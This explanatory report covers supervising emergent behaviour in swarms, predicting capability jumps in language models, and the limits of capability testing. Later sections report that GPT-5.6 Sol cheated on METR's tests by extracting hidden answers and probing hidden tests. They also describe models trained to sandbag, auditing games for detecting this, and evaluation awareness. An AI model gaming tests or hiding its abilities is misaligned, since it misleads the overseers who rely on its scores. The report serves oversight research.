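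The measure is quick to compute and has a fixed range, but it also has an error, which a supervisor can calculate. If 40 chickens settle in the eight zones at random, the entropy is on average about 0.13 bits below the maximum, so the measure shows a little emergence even though the chickens have not organised themselves. Richter claims only that the measure ranks situations. On his scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.4 means more emergence than 0.2, but not necessarily twice as much.

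The measure misses some differences in how the chickens are grouped. It gives 2 bits whether the two occupied zones are next to each other or at opposite ends of the cage, although the chickens form one crowd in the first arrangement and two in the second. Richter also measures horizontal and vertical position separately, which hides more differences. Whether the flock splits evenly between two diagonally opposite corners or among all four, half the chickens are on the left and half are at the top, so two large crowds give the same readings as four small ones.

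A measure based on distance would distinguish some of these cases. The average distance from the centre of the flock is half a zone when the chickens occupy two neighbouring zones, and three and a half zones when they occupy the two ends. Richter lists several such measures, and ran some of the chicken experiments with an alternative to entropy.

The result also depends on which attribute the observer looks at. In one of Richter's illustrations, nine balls stand in a neat formation, but four are red and five are green, so their colours have an entropy of 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1. In another, the nine balls are in disorderly positions, but eight have the same colour, so the colour entropy is only 0.50 bits. The first group is therefore more ordered in position and the second in colour.

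### Whether emergence is in the system

Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, conclude from such cases that emergence happens in the observer, not in the system. They describe an observer as a set of detectors that each give a yes-or-no answer. Emergence occurs when another detector switches on and shortens the overall description. For example, a listener who recognises a word no longer needs to list its sounds. Scientific models count as detectors too. A person walking through a city may miss a pattern that is obvious in a satellite photograph of the same city.

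Different observers can disagree about whether something has emerged, but whether a chicken has died does not depend on which attribute the supervisor measures. A supervisor can therefore start from the harm and work back to attributes that change before it happens, without settling what "really" emerges. However, this leaves the supervisor with no detector for a harm that nobody has thought of.

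### How Richter tested the supervisor

Richter counted dead chickens in simulation runs of 10,000 time steps. He first ran the simulation without any control, and then with fixed rules that made a noise when the clustering measures crossed set thresholds. He tried different thresholds, noise lengths and noise intensities. He then used the best fixed rule as the standard for judging a controller that had to learn its own rules.

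This comparison is tougher than one with an unsupervised cage. Anyone who knows that noise scatters chickens can write a reasonable one-line rule, so a learning controller is worth its complexity only if it does better than such a rule, or does as well in situations where nobody knows what rule to write.

Richter's learner, a learning classifier system, keeps if-then rules that people can potentially read and strengthens those that lead to rewards. He found that the number of trials it needed depended largely on the complexity of the task. To speed up learning, he divided the task among several learners working in parallel, but the gain depended largely on how the designer divided it, so the method still relied on someone who understood the problem.

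The controller responded to clustering, but Richter compared controllers by the number of deaths. If he had compared them by clustering alone, a controller that never stopped the noise might have scored very well, even if the chickens were too frightened to eat. *Measurement and Control of Self-organised Behaviour in Robot Swarms* (Mnif, Richter and colleagues, 2007) applied the same architecture to a robot swarm, also to prevent unwanted group behaviour.

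### Control without a supervisor

Sometimes a designer can get the wanted pattern by choosing the parts' own rules, with no one measuring the whole. Dittrich and Kreyssig (2011), in *Emergent Control*, compare this approach with ordinary feedback. Suppose a system should contain a certain number of objects, the target, and currently contains x. A feedback controller counts them and changes their number at the rate

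k · (target − x)

Without a controller, new objects could appear at a constant rate of k · target while each existing object vanishes at rate k. The total, x, would then change at the rate k · target − k · x, the same as with a controller.

In a simulation on a 100-by-100 grid with a target of 2,500 objects, the local rules kept the number almost exactly on target. The feedback controller took at least 20 steps to get acceptably close and kept oscillating afterwards. Dittrich and Kreyssig conclude that feedback tends to need fewer resources but be less stable in large, decentralised systems.

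The set-up was unfavourable to feedback, however. Dittrich and Kreyssig set k to 1, so under the local rules every object vanished at every step and about 2,500 new ones replaced them. Replacing everything at each step makes it easy to stay on target, but it requires many new objects. The feedback controller could add and remove objects only at the left of the grid, but it counted them in the 83 columns furthest to the right. Its corrections therefore took time to show up in its readings, and such a delay can itself cause oscillation.

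Their other example, a population of numbers, is harder to control with feedback. The program repeatedly picks three numbers at random, makes a slightly changed copy of the one furthest from their average, and overwrites a random member of the population with the copy. The numbers soon form clusters. A supervisor can easily count the clusters, but Dittrich and Kreyssig say it is unclear what a feedback controller should do to add or remove one.

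Dittrich and Kreyssig ran the program with many population sizes, plotted the number of clusters against population size, and used the graph to find the size that gives a desired number of clusters. They did not have to derive the relationship mathematically. A feedback controller could also have used the graph, by adding or removing objects. Their result is encouraging for AI oversight because it shows that a supervisor can control an emergent property without a theory of how it arises. But they could rerun their program as often as they liked, whereas with a language model each point on such a graph may require training a new model.

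### An energy network under attack

*Architectures for Robust Self-Organizing Energy Systems under Information and Control Constraints* (Frost and Nieße, 2026) studies a case closer to present-day AI agents. In a simulated neighbourhood, software agents manage wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and households, and exchange messages to agree on a plan that uses as much of the local electricity as possible. One compromised agent puts false power values in its messages.

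Frost and Nieße summarise earlier experiments in which they gave a neural network four levels of information for spotting the attack. The lowest level included only which agent sent a message and when. The second added delays and traffic volume, the third the contents of the messages, and the fourth the technical limits of each device. They also varied whether an observer monitored the whole network, a group of agents or a single agent.

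No arrangement of observers detected the attack reliably without access to the contents of the messages. Detection became satisfactory once the contents were included, and observers that each watched a single agent did best. Contents matter because false values need not affect the timing or number of messages. In the newer experiments, the time the agents took to agree and the number of messages they sent both stayed within their normal ranges during the attack, but the quality of the plan did not. A supervisor who watched only the message traffic would have seen nothing unusual. A company that logs when its AI agents use a tool, but not what they do with it, could miss an attack for the same reason.

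Cutting off the compromised agent returned the quality of the plan to its normal range, both with a central controller and with local controllers that passed the warning from neighbour to neighbour. However, the local controllers sometimes pushed the number of messages above normal. Cutting off an agent also leaves its turbine or battery unmanaged. A central controller can give the job to another agent, but local controllers may not have enough information to do so.

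These results come from one simulated neighbourhood and one kind of attack, and the controller's observer had access to detailed data. In a real neighbourhood, privacy rules may forbid a central observer from reading the messages. Frost and Nieße therefore suggest that a central observer watch the message traffic while local observers read the contents.

### Two proposals for a general theory

The studies so far each measure success differently, which makes them hard to compare. Li, Ren and Lu (2026), in *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, propose three measures for any self-organising system. Controllability is the probability that the system stays within a target range for a whole run. Reproducibility is how similar separate runs are. Formalizability is the share of the relevant requirements, such as "the robots never collide", that software can prove.

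Controllability is the most useful of these measures because it comes with a rule for how much testing is enough. If a swarm stays in range in all of M independent runs, its controllability is at least 0.05^(1/M) with 95% confidence. A thousand runs without a failure give a lower bound of 0.997, and about 3,000 give 0.999. Li and colleagues ask for 10,000, which is more than their formula requires at this confidence level. The rule fails if real conditions differ from test conditions. The other two measures are less informative about safety, because a swarm that crashes the same way every time is perfectly reproducible, and formalizability depends on which requirements someone chooses to list.

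Li and colleagues also hypothesise that mildly constraining a swarm improves its controllability, reproducibility and adaptability together, while stronger constraints reduce adaptability. They say that a simple mathematical model supports this. But adaptability in the model equals e^(−γλ), where λ is the strength of the constraint and γ is a positive constant, so even mild constraints reduce it, which contradicts the first half of the hypothesis.

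Experiments have not settled the matter. The paper's opening example, a swarm of drones that recovers within three seconds once its constraints are about 40% weaker, is an illustrative story based on other literature. In a pilot simulation with 30 agents, controllability stayed at about 0.945 whatever the constraint. In another with 40 agents, controllability and reproducibility showed signs of falling at a moderate constraint, although under the model both should rise. Li and colleagues state that the pilot shows only that their procedure can be carried out and does not test any hypothesis.

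A follow-up by two of the three, Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, argues that capability and controllability have separate thresholds. Capability, S, runs from 0 to 1 and feeds on itself. In the simplest version it settles where

S = 1 − e^(−ΓS)

and Γ is the amount of further capability that a small unit of capability produces. If Γ is 1 or less, the only solution is zero. If Γ is 1.5, capability settles at 0.58. The same equation gives the final size of an epidemic, which takes off only if each case causes more than one new case.

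The controllability threshold applies to the "gate", meaning whatever permits or blocks the system's actions. Following Ashby's law of requisite variety, Li and Lu require the gate to handle log₂(1 + M·S) bits of behaviour, where M is the size of the range of tasks. The gate loses capacity over time, for instance when staff leave, so the supervisor has to keep adding more. Once capacity falls below the requirement, the loss speeds up. Suppose a gate needs 10 bits and loses 10% of its capacity a month. Adding 1 bit a month maintains it. If falling below 10 bits raises the loss to 30%, the supervisor must add more than 3 bits a month to restore it.

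The idea that control is harder to regain than to keep is plausible, but some of the conclusions are weaker than they look. Li and Lu claim that the upper limit on the cost of the gate grows with the range of tasks and not with capability. This is true only because they define capability so that it cannot exceed 1. When capability is below 1, doubling S raises the cost exactly as much as doubling M, since the formula contains only their product. They also say that the two thresholds have no quantity in common, yet S appears in the requirement for the gate.

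Li and Lu's main point is that more capability does not automatically bring more control, because a developer can make a model better at finding software flaws without improving the filter that supervises it. They acknowledge that nobody has verified their claims on a real system or proven that the two thresholds are independent in practice.

### From simple rules to trained networks

Designers wrote the rules that the simulated chickens and energy agents follow, but they did not write the rules a language model uses to find software flaws. Li and colleagues treat language models only as a contrast case for a similar reason. They say their framework does not apply when a system has no identifiable local rules, or no stable link between its parts and its overall behaviour.

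Richter also knew what to measure, because crowding depends on position. A language model computes an enormous number of activations, and a supervisor does not know in advance which of them relate to a particular skill. Calculating the entropy of any of them would be easy, but the result might be as irrelevant to the skill as the balls' colour is to crowding. Li and Lu's tests illustrate the difficulty. They checked whether candidate measures behaved like a genuine collective property, for example by staying stable as the system grew. Nine candidates failed, including measures of capability and of internal representations. The two that passed came from simulated feedback systems with simple, known equations.

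Another difference is that a crowd of chickens forms gradually and in view, so the supervisor can break it up early. A dangerous skill in a model, like the attack code behind the ten-token phrase, may give no such warning.

In one respect, it is easier to try an intervention in simulation with a language model, because a developer can run an exact copy of the model. But the developer cannot copy all the users, websites and attackers it will encounter. Further training may also change the model, whereas Richter's chickens follow the same rules throughout.

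The methods should transfer best to groups of AI agents, where operators can read the agents' messages and disconnect a single agent, as in the energy network. For a single model's skills, the closest equivalent is probably Dittrich and Kreyssig's graph of clusters against population size. Developers can similarly plot test scores against model size and see whether the curve is smooth enough to predict the next model's score.

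## Whether new capabilities appear predictably as models grow

One such curve is smooth. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls in a regular way as developers add weights and training text. Researchers describe this with a scaling law, most often in the form that Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

loss = c + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five symbols to results from smaller models.

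But a supervisor needs to know when a model will be able to find software flaws, rather than what its loss will be. A skill can stay near zero through several model sizes while the loss falls steadily, then jump before the supervisor has had time to prepare.

### The claim and the reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), reports that Wei, Tay and colleagues listed 137 of them. The survey also cites other researchers' results on three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

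Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and each step succeeds or fails independently:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves throughout, but someone who counts only finished tasks sees almost nothing until the steps are about 80% reliable.

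The addition results fit this account. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, then 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Per-digit accuracy rises by roughly 20 points over the first doubling in size and 50 points over nearly four more doublings, so the jump disappears. Schaeffer and colleagues found much the same when they rescored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by counting wrong tokens.

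They also blamed small tests. A model that completes one task in 1,000 has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 tasks, so a rare ability may seem absent.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

A supervisor still needs to know how often a model completes the whole task, because an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten has not broken in. The success rate per step is worth measuring because it changes before the success rate for the whole task does, but a small error in the first produces a larger error in the prediction of the second. If the true rate per step is between 87% and 93%, the chance of completing ten steps is between 25% and 48%. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, whereas an agent that notices its mistakes can go back and fix them.

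Partial credit can be misleading too. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 to 4237 + 5487 may have only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. They also dispute Schaeffer and colleagues' test for a jump, which was whether the range of scores was more than 100 times the median gap between successive models' scores. Any such cut-off is fairly arbitrary. Berti and colleagues suggest that 20 might be enough, but their own example of a jump, with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, comes to only 8.5.

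*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. The researchers trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On eight sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2. (At that loss, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%, as a geometric average.) The threshold was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability that a model gave to the right answer, which can rise by any small amount.

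Scores climbed gradually after this threshold rather than jumping, which helps a supervisor who tests often. But Du and colleagues found the value of 2.2 by training models that crossed it, so a supervisor can't use it to predict the threshold for a skill that no model has yet.

Loss can also fail to reflect skill when the training text changes. Elhady and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues describe, further trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta on Basque and other languages. Versions also trained on some English predicted the new language no better than versions trained without it, but scored up to seven points higher on tests. The versions trained without English had lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

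Some tasks have a strict minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard type of language model, needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty. Changing the metric does not remove that limit. However, the problem is artificial, and nobody has a comparable result for finding software flaws.

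### The part played by chance

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds that differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error.

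The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Someone who trained a single model at each size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on the seeds. Highly successful models first appeared at three layers, well below the size at which most models succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same split in Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. They made 80 copies of a model with 0.5 billion weights, scrambled the last layers of each copy differently, and retrained the copies on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions and others scored close to zero. When the share was above 20%, all 80 relearned it. This is weaker evidence about new skills, since the original model already knew the multiple-choice format.

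Chance matters for oversight because a developer usually trains only one model of the largest size. Suppose 30% of training runs at some size produce a dangerous skill. A developer who trains one model has a 70% chance of not getting the skill, and may wrongly conclude that models of that size are safe. Ten runs would cut the chance that no model has the skill to about 3%, but would cost ten times as much.

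Seed-to-seed variation may also explain why performance looks smooth in surveys of many models. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of publicly listed models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. An average over thousands of models would look gradual even if each model either had a skill or lacked it.

The random seed also affects when a model acquires a capability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small open models, from ten seeds at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. The models that learned it did so at widely varying points in training, and larger ones tended to learn it earlier.

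In the runs that the researchers examined closely, the probability of the right answer jumped between consecutive checkpoints. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, changed at the same time. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the checkpoint from before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the skill.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) would want this kind of internal evidence before calling an ability emergent. According to Berti and colleagues, they argue from complexity science that no curve of test scores, smooth or abrupt, can establish whether an ability is emergent. They require a simpler description of the network's internal workings that predicts its behaviour without tracking individual weights, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking its molecules. They require strong evidence for language models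 because training on so much human text might produce impressive results without any such internal reorganisation.

A description like that would be very useful to a supervisor because it could supply the state variable that Kalman's tests need. But Berti and colleagues say researchers have not tested most of the 137 abilities against this standard.

### Forecasts and their errors

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when a skill would arrive using only models that still scored close to chance. They had noticed that fine-tuning on a task makes the skill appear in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning examples move its appearance earlier still. Their method has four parts:

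1. Take checkpoints from the training of a model with 3 billion weights, and fine-tune each on varying numbers of examples, n.
2. Describe the scores for each n by a line that is flat until the loss falls to a threshold T and then rises: score = floor + slope × max(T − loss, 0).
3. Describe how the threshold moves with the number of examples: T = k·(log n)^r + m.
4. Extend this curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the threshold without fine-tuning.

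The researchers checked their predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. For exam questions and mathematical word problems, they could predict the threshold well from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power of the first model to show the skill. For common-sense questions and judgements of grammar, they needed models trained with about half.

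A small error in loss can mean a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues also forecast how large Meta's LLaMA 2 models would have to be to start solving a set of hard programming problems. The largest model, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16% of them. Their forecast was 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The loss at 325 billion weights would be only 0.15 lower than the 70-billion model's, so at this size an error of 0.1 in loss would change the predicted number of weights by a factor of nearly three. They had no larger model to check the forecast against.

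For a dangerous skill, this method has the further drawback that someone must collect examples of it and train models on them.

Berti and colleagues review several alternatives. Hu and colleagues let a model attempt a task repeatedly until it succeeds, which can reveal success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero. They tried this only on models with up to 2.4 billion weights. Chen and colleagues predicted the loss from computing power and then test scores from the loss, with a relative error of 5% for a model with 7 billion weights and 10% for one with 13 billion. OpenAI extrapolated much further in its forecasts for GPT-4, across a thousandfold increase in computing power, but Snell and colleagues point out that these forecasts concerned skills smaller models already showed.

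Such results may give too favourable a picture, because success varies widely by task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell as the loss improved, changed direction or jumped. Small details mattered too. One test of common sense produced an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another that differed in the number of answer choices and other details.

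Better technique might raise that share. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, show that even the smooth curve for the loss takes a lot of work to find. They varied training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 settings at each model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They still warn that small errors compound when the law is extrapolated. They also assume that models with equal loss on the same training data have equal capabilities, but accept that researchers often can't tell in advance what those capabilities will be.

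Forecasts within a single training run can be more precise. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports on 30 tiny models that learned to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The skill depends on an attention pattern that formed about 975 steps earlier. Howe used the pattern's timing to predict when the skill would appear, and was correct to within about 150 steps in all 15 runs held back for checking. A constant guess of 6,525 steps would never have been off by more than 875, so the method did improve on guessing, but the task was fairly easy.

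Howe then changed the artificial language so that the same attention pattern was useful for another purpose. The alarm now went off falsely in all ten models that Howe had prevented from acquiring the skill. An alarm that also required early signs of the skill in the model's behaviour gave no false alarms, but designing it required understanding how the skill works, and nobody has that understanding of how models find software flaws.

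### A steady index and a sudden score

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into an index of general capability. The best score on this index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. But the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026.

The score on one benchmark can rise sharply while an index of several benchmarks rises steadily. Suppose ability rises at a constant rate and the score on a set of puzzles goes from 3% to 84.6% in nine months. By our calculation from the S-shaped formula used in psychometrics, the score would be about 15% after three months and 50% after six. It climbs fastest as ability passes the difficulty of the puzzles. The index can rise steadily because its benchmarks reach this point at different times.

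A supervisor who expects the index to rise by 15 points next year still has to find out how difficult the skill of interest is. While every model scores zero, the supervisor can tell only that the skill is beyond current models. Once a few models score 1% or 3%, the supervisor can start to fit a curve, but by then models may be only months away from performing the skill reliably.

Forecasts are most useful for deciding when to test. If a developer's next model will use ten times the computing power of the last, it will be well beyond the two- to fourfold range of Snell and colleagues' forecasts. The developer would then have to test checkpoints during training, perhaps each time the computing power used has doubled, and allow many attempts at each task so that rare successes show up. Even then, a score of zero might only mean that the test failed to bring out a skill the model has.

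## What capability tests reveal and miss

Suppose a model tries to break into a practice computer network 300 times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. As in the swarm tests, n independent runs without a success put the rate below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence.

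One genuine success shows that a model has a skill, but 300 failures in a row only suggest that its success rate is below about 1%. That may not stop an attacker, because someone who makes 300 attempts at a 1% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit also applies only to the prompt, tools and time allowance used in the test. A better prompt might raise the rate to 50%, and the 300 failures could not rule that out.

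*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) accepts such a prompt as evidence of a capability only if it is "reasonable", meaning that it doesn't supply the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can tell a model to translate like a professional but can't give it a French-English dictionary.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness can matter even more than the prompt. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. The score depends on whether the agent finishes and how many actions it takes.

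In September 2026 the organisation that runs the benchmark tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
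| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. It also cost less than the Standard harness at every level of effort.

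Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The news site TNW pointed this out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also traced a misleading comparison that many outlets had repeated, including TNW itself. Reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

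ARC Prize will publish both kinds of score because the Standard harness compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. Someone who wants to know whether a model could be dangerous needs the adapter score or, preferably, the score from the best harness anybody could build.

The standard score can greatly understate what a model can do. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Anyone who relied on the leaderboard would have concluded that Sol could hardly play the game, when the obstacle was two settings. A supervisor who approves a model based on a test has therefore approved it only in the harness used for that test,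 and the model needs to be tested again if the harness changes.

### What counts as a success

A pass is stronger evidence than a failure, but only if the model passed by using the skill being tested. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

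METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
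|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The two larger ones are extrapolations far beyond the longest tasks in the test. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

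None of the three treatments gives a supervisor the information they want. If Sol cheated on a task, it might still have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits Sol with a skill it did not use, although finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is itself a capability that a supervisor would want to measure. A rule that restricted models with a time horizon above 50 hours would not restrict Sol under METR's usual scoring, but would under the other two treatments.

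METR also believes that the harness prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Rewording the instructions might therefore change the measured capability by changing the model's propensity to cheat. METR relied on other evidence, benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. This judgment may well be right, but it is an expert opinion used in place of a measurement.

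### Recovering a skill that researchers have hidden

It's hard to tell how well testers bring out capabilities in ordinary models, because nobody knows what they missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding skills themselves. They fine-tuned models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password, and compared the results with how the models performed with it.

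Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance when the task was to write a long answer, such as a computer program or a mathematical solution. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on one area often unlocked others, even when each area had its own password.

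The results were worse without good examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on answers from a weaker model, which contained many mistakes, performance often stayed far below the hidden level however many answers they used. Reinforcement learning needs no examples, only a way to tell whether an answer is correct. It recovered most of the skill at writing and criticising code but did badly on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. This is a serious gap in testing for dangerous capabilities, because a model may one day have skills that no person can demonstrate.

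A password lock added by fine-tuning could also be unusually easy to undo. To check this, the researchers trained tiny models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. They could still unlock these models, but needed two to four times as many examples.

In 2025 Felix Hofstätter and colleagues built a tougher lock for *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of ways to recover hidden skills. Their "circuit-broken" models use a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activations on the hidden subject. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on both kinds of model. These are the percentages of questions that the models answered correctly, for base models and for versions trained to follow instructions:

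| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first words of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Training small adjustments to selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

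The last method, Niyigaba and colleagues' own, picks out the parts of the attention mechanism that changed most when a model was underperforming. It gave the most consistent results, though two simple prompting methods did slightly better on the password-locked base model. Supplying the first words of the answer was the best method in the table for one circuit-broken model and nearly the worst for the other. Full fine-tuning, which had worked so well for Greenblatt and colleagues, recovered little from the password-locked models here, and its results varied a lot between runs.

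The results were also uneven when the researchers simply instructed ordinary models to do badly on multiple-choice exam questions. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

A supervisor who tries only one method could therefore miss most of a capability, and can't tell in advance which method will work. The supervisor should try several and use the highest score, because a high score is evidence of the capability, while a low one may only mean that the method was unsuitable. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the supervisor should then repeat the best-scoring method on new questions.

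### Auditors who don't know what is hidden

The researchers in these experiments knew there was something to find, but an auditor who sees a low score has to decide whether the model is weak or is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its partners tested auditors on this.

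One team prepared five models, named after trees, for auditors to examine. Cedar had a password lock and did worse than it could on many kinds of task. Oak did so only on hacking exercises. Baobab, Maple and Yew had no hidden capabilities, but to confuse the auditors, the team made Maple sometimes switch languages while reasoning and made Baobab use too many double negatives.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure activations. They judged one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three models that were not sandbagging, and said they were confident that Cedar was the only one fit for release.

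Innocent models can look suspicious to someone searching for deception. Baobab scored 49.9% on a science test, and an automated analyst argued that a score so close to half might be deliberate. Yew was a copy of a small model that the auditors already knew to be harmless, padded with layers that did nothing. Because it looked like a larger model, the auditors expected it to perform better and concluded that it was deliberately underperforming. Prompting also misled them, because some prompts improved the innocent models more than they improved Cedar.

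The auditors then had 80 more hours and could also train the models. For each test, they fine-tuned a model on one correct answer from a stronger model and measured how much its score rose. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors changed their minds about it. They also cleared Maple. But they ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking exercises. They also lowered their suspicion of Oak, which they had judged correctly. Their final result was two out of five.

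After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. One correct example of the task was therefore enough to bring out everything both models were hiding. Training on examples from a different task did not expose Oak, and training the models not to refuse requests exposed neither.

Recovering a hidden skill was thus easier than proving that a model had hidden it. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test from a single example, although it had not been holding back. This false alarm matters less to a supervisor who only wants to know what a model could do, since anyone able to fine-tune Baobab could get the same improvement. But training can also raise a score well beyond a model's original ability. Most of the models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after one example, because the computer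 opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Oak similarly gained 35 points, far more than the 13 that its password unlocked.

The game involved one team of auditors and only ten models, including those in an earlier trial round, so we can't use it to estimate how often auditors are wrong in general. In the trial round, where the models were simpler and had no confusing habits, the auditors accused no innocent model and missed one of two sandbaggers. The final game was hard by design, because the opposing team could train a model directly to underperform. A model that picked up the behaviour by accident might show it in its chain of thought, but it might also be harder to unlock than one with a password.

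### Models that recognise tests

A test score may also fail to predict how a model performs in real use if the model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of it in 2025. They showed a model each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether the transcript came from a test or from real use.

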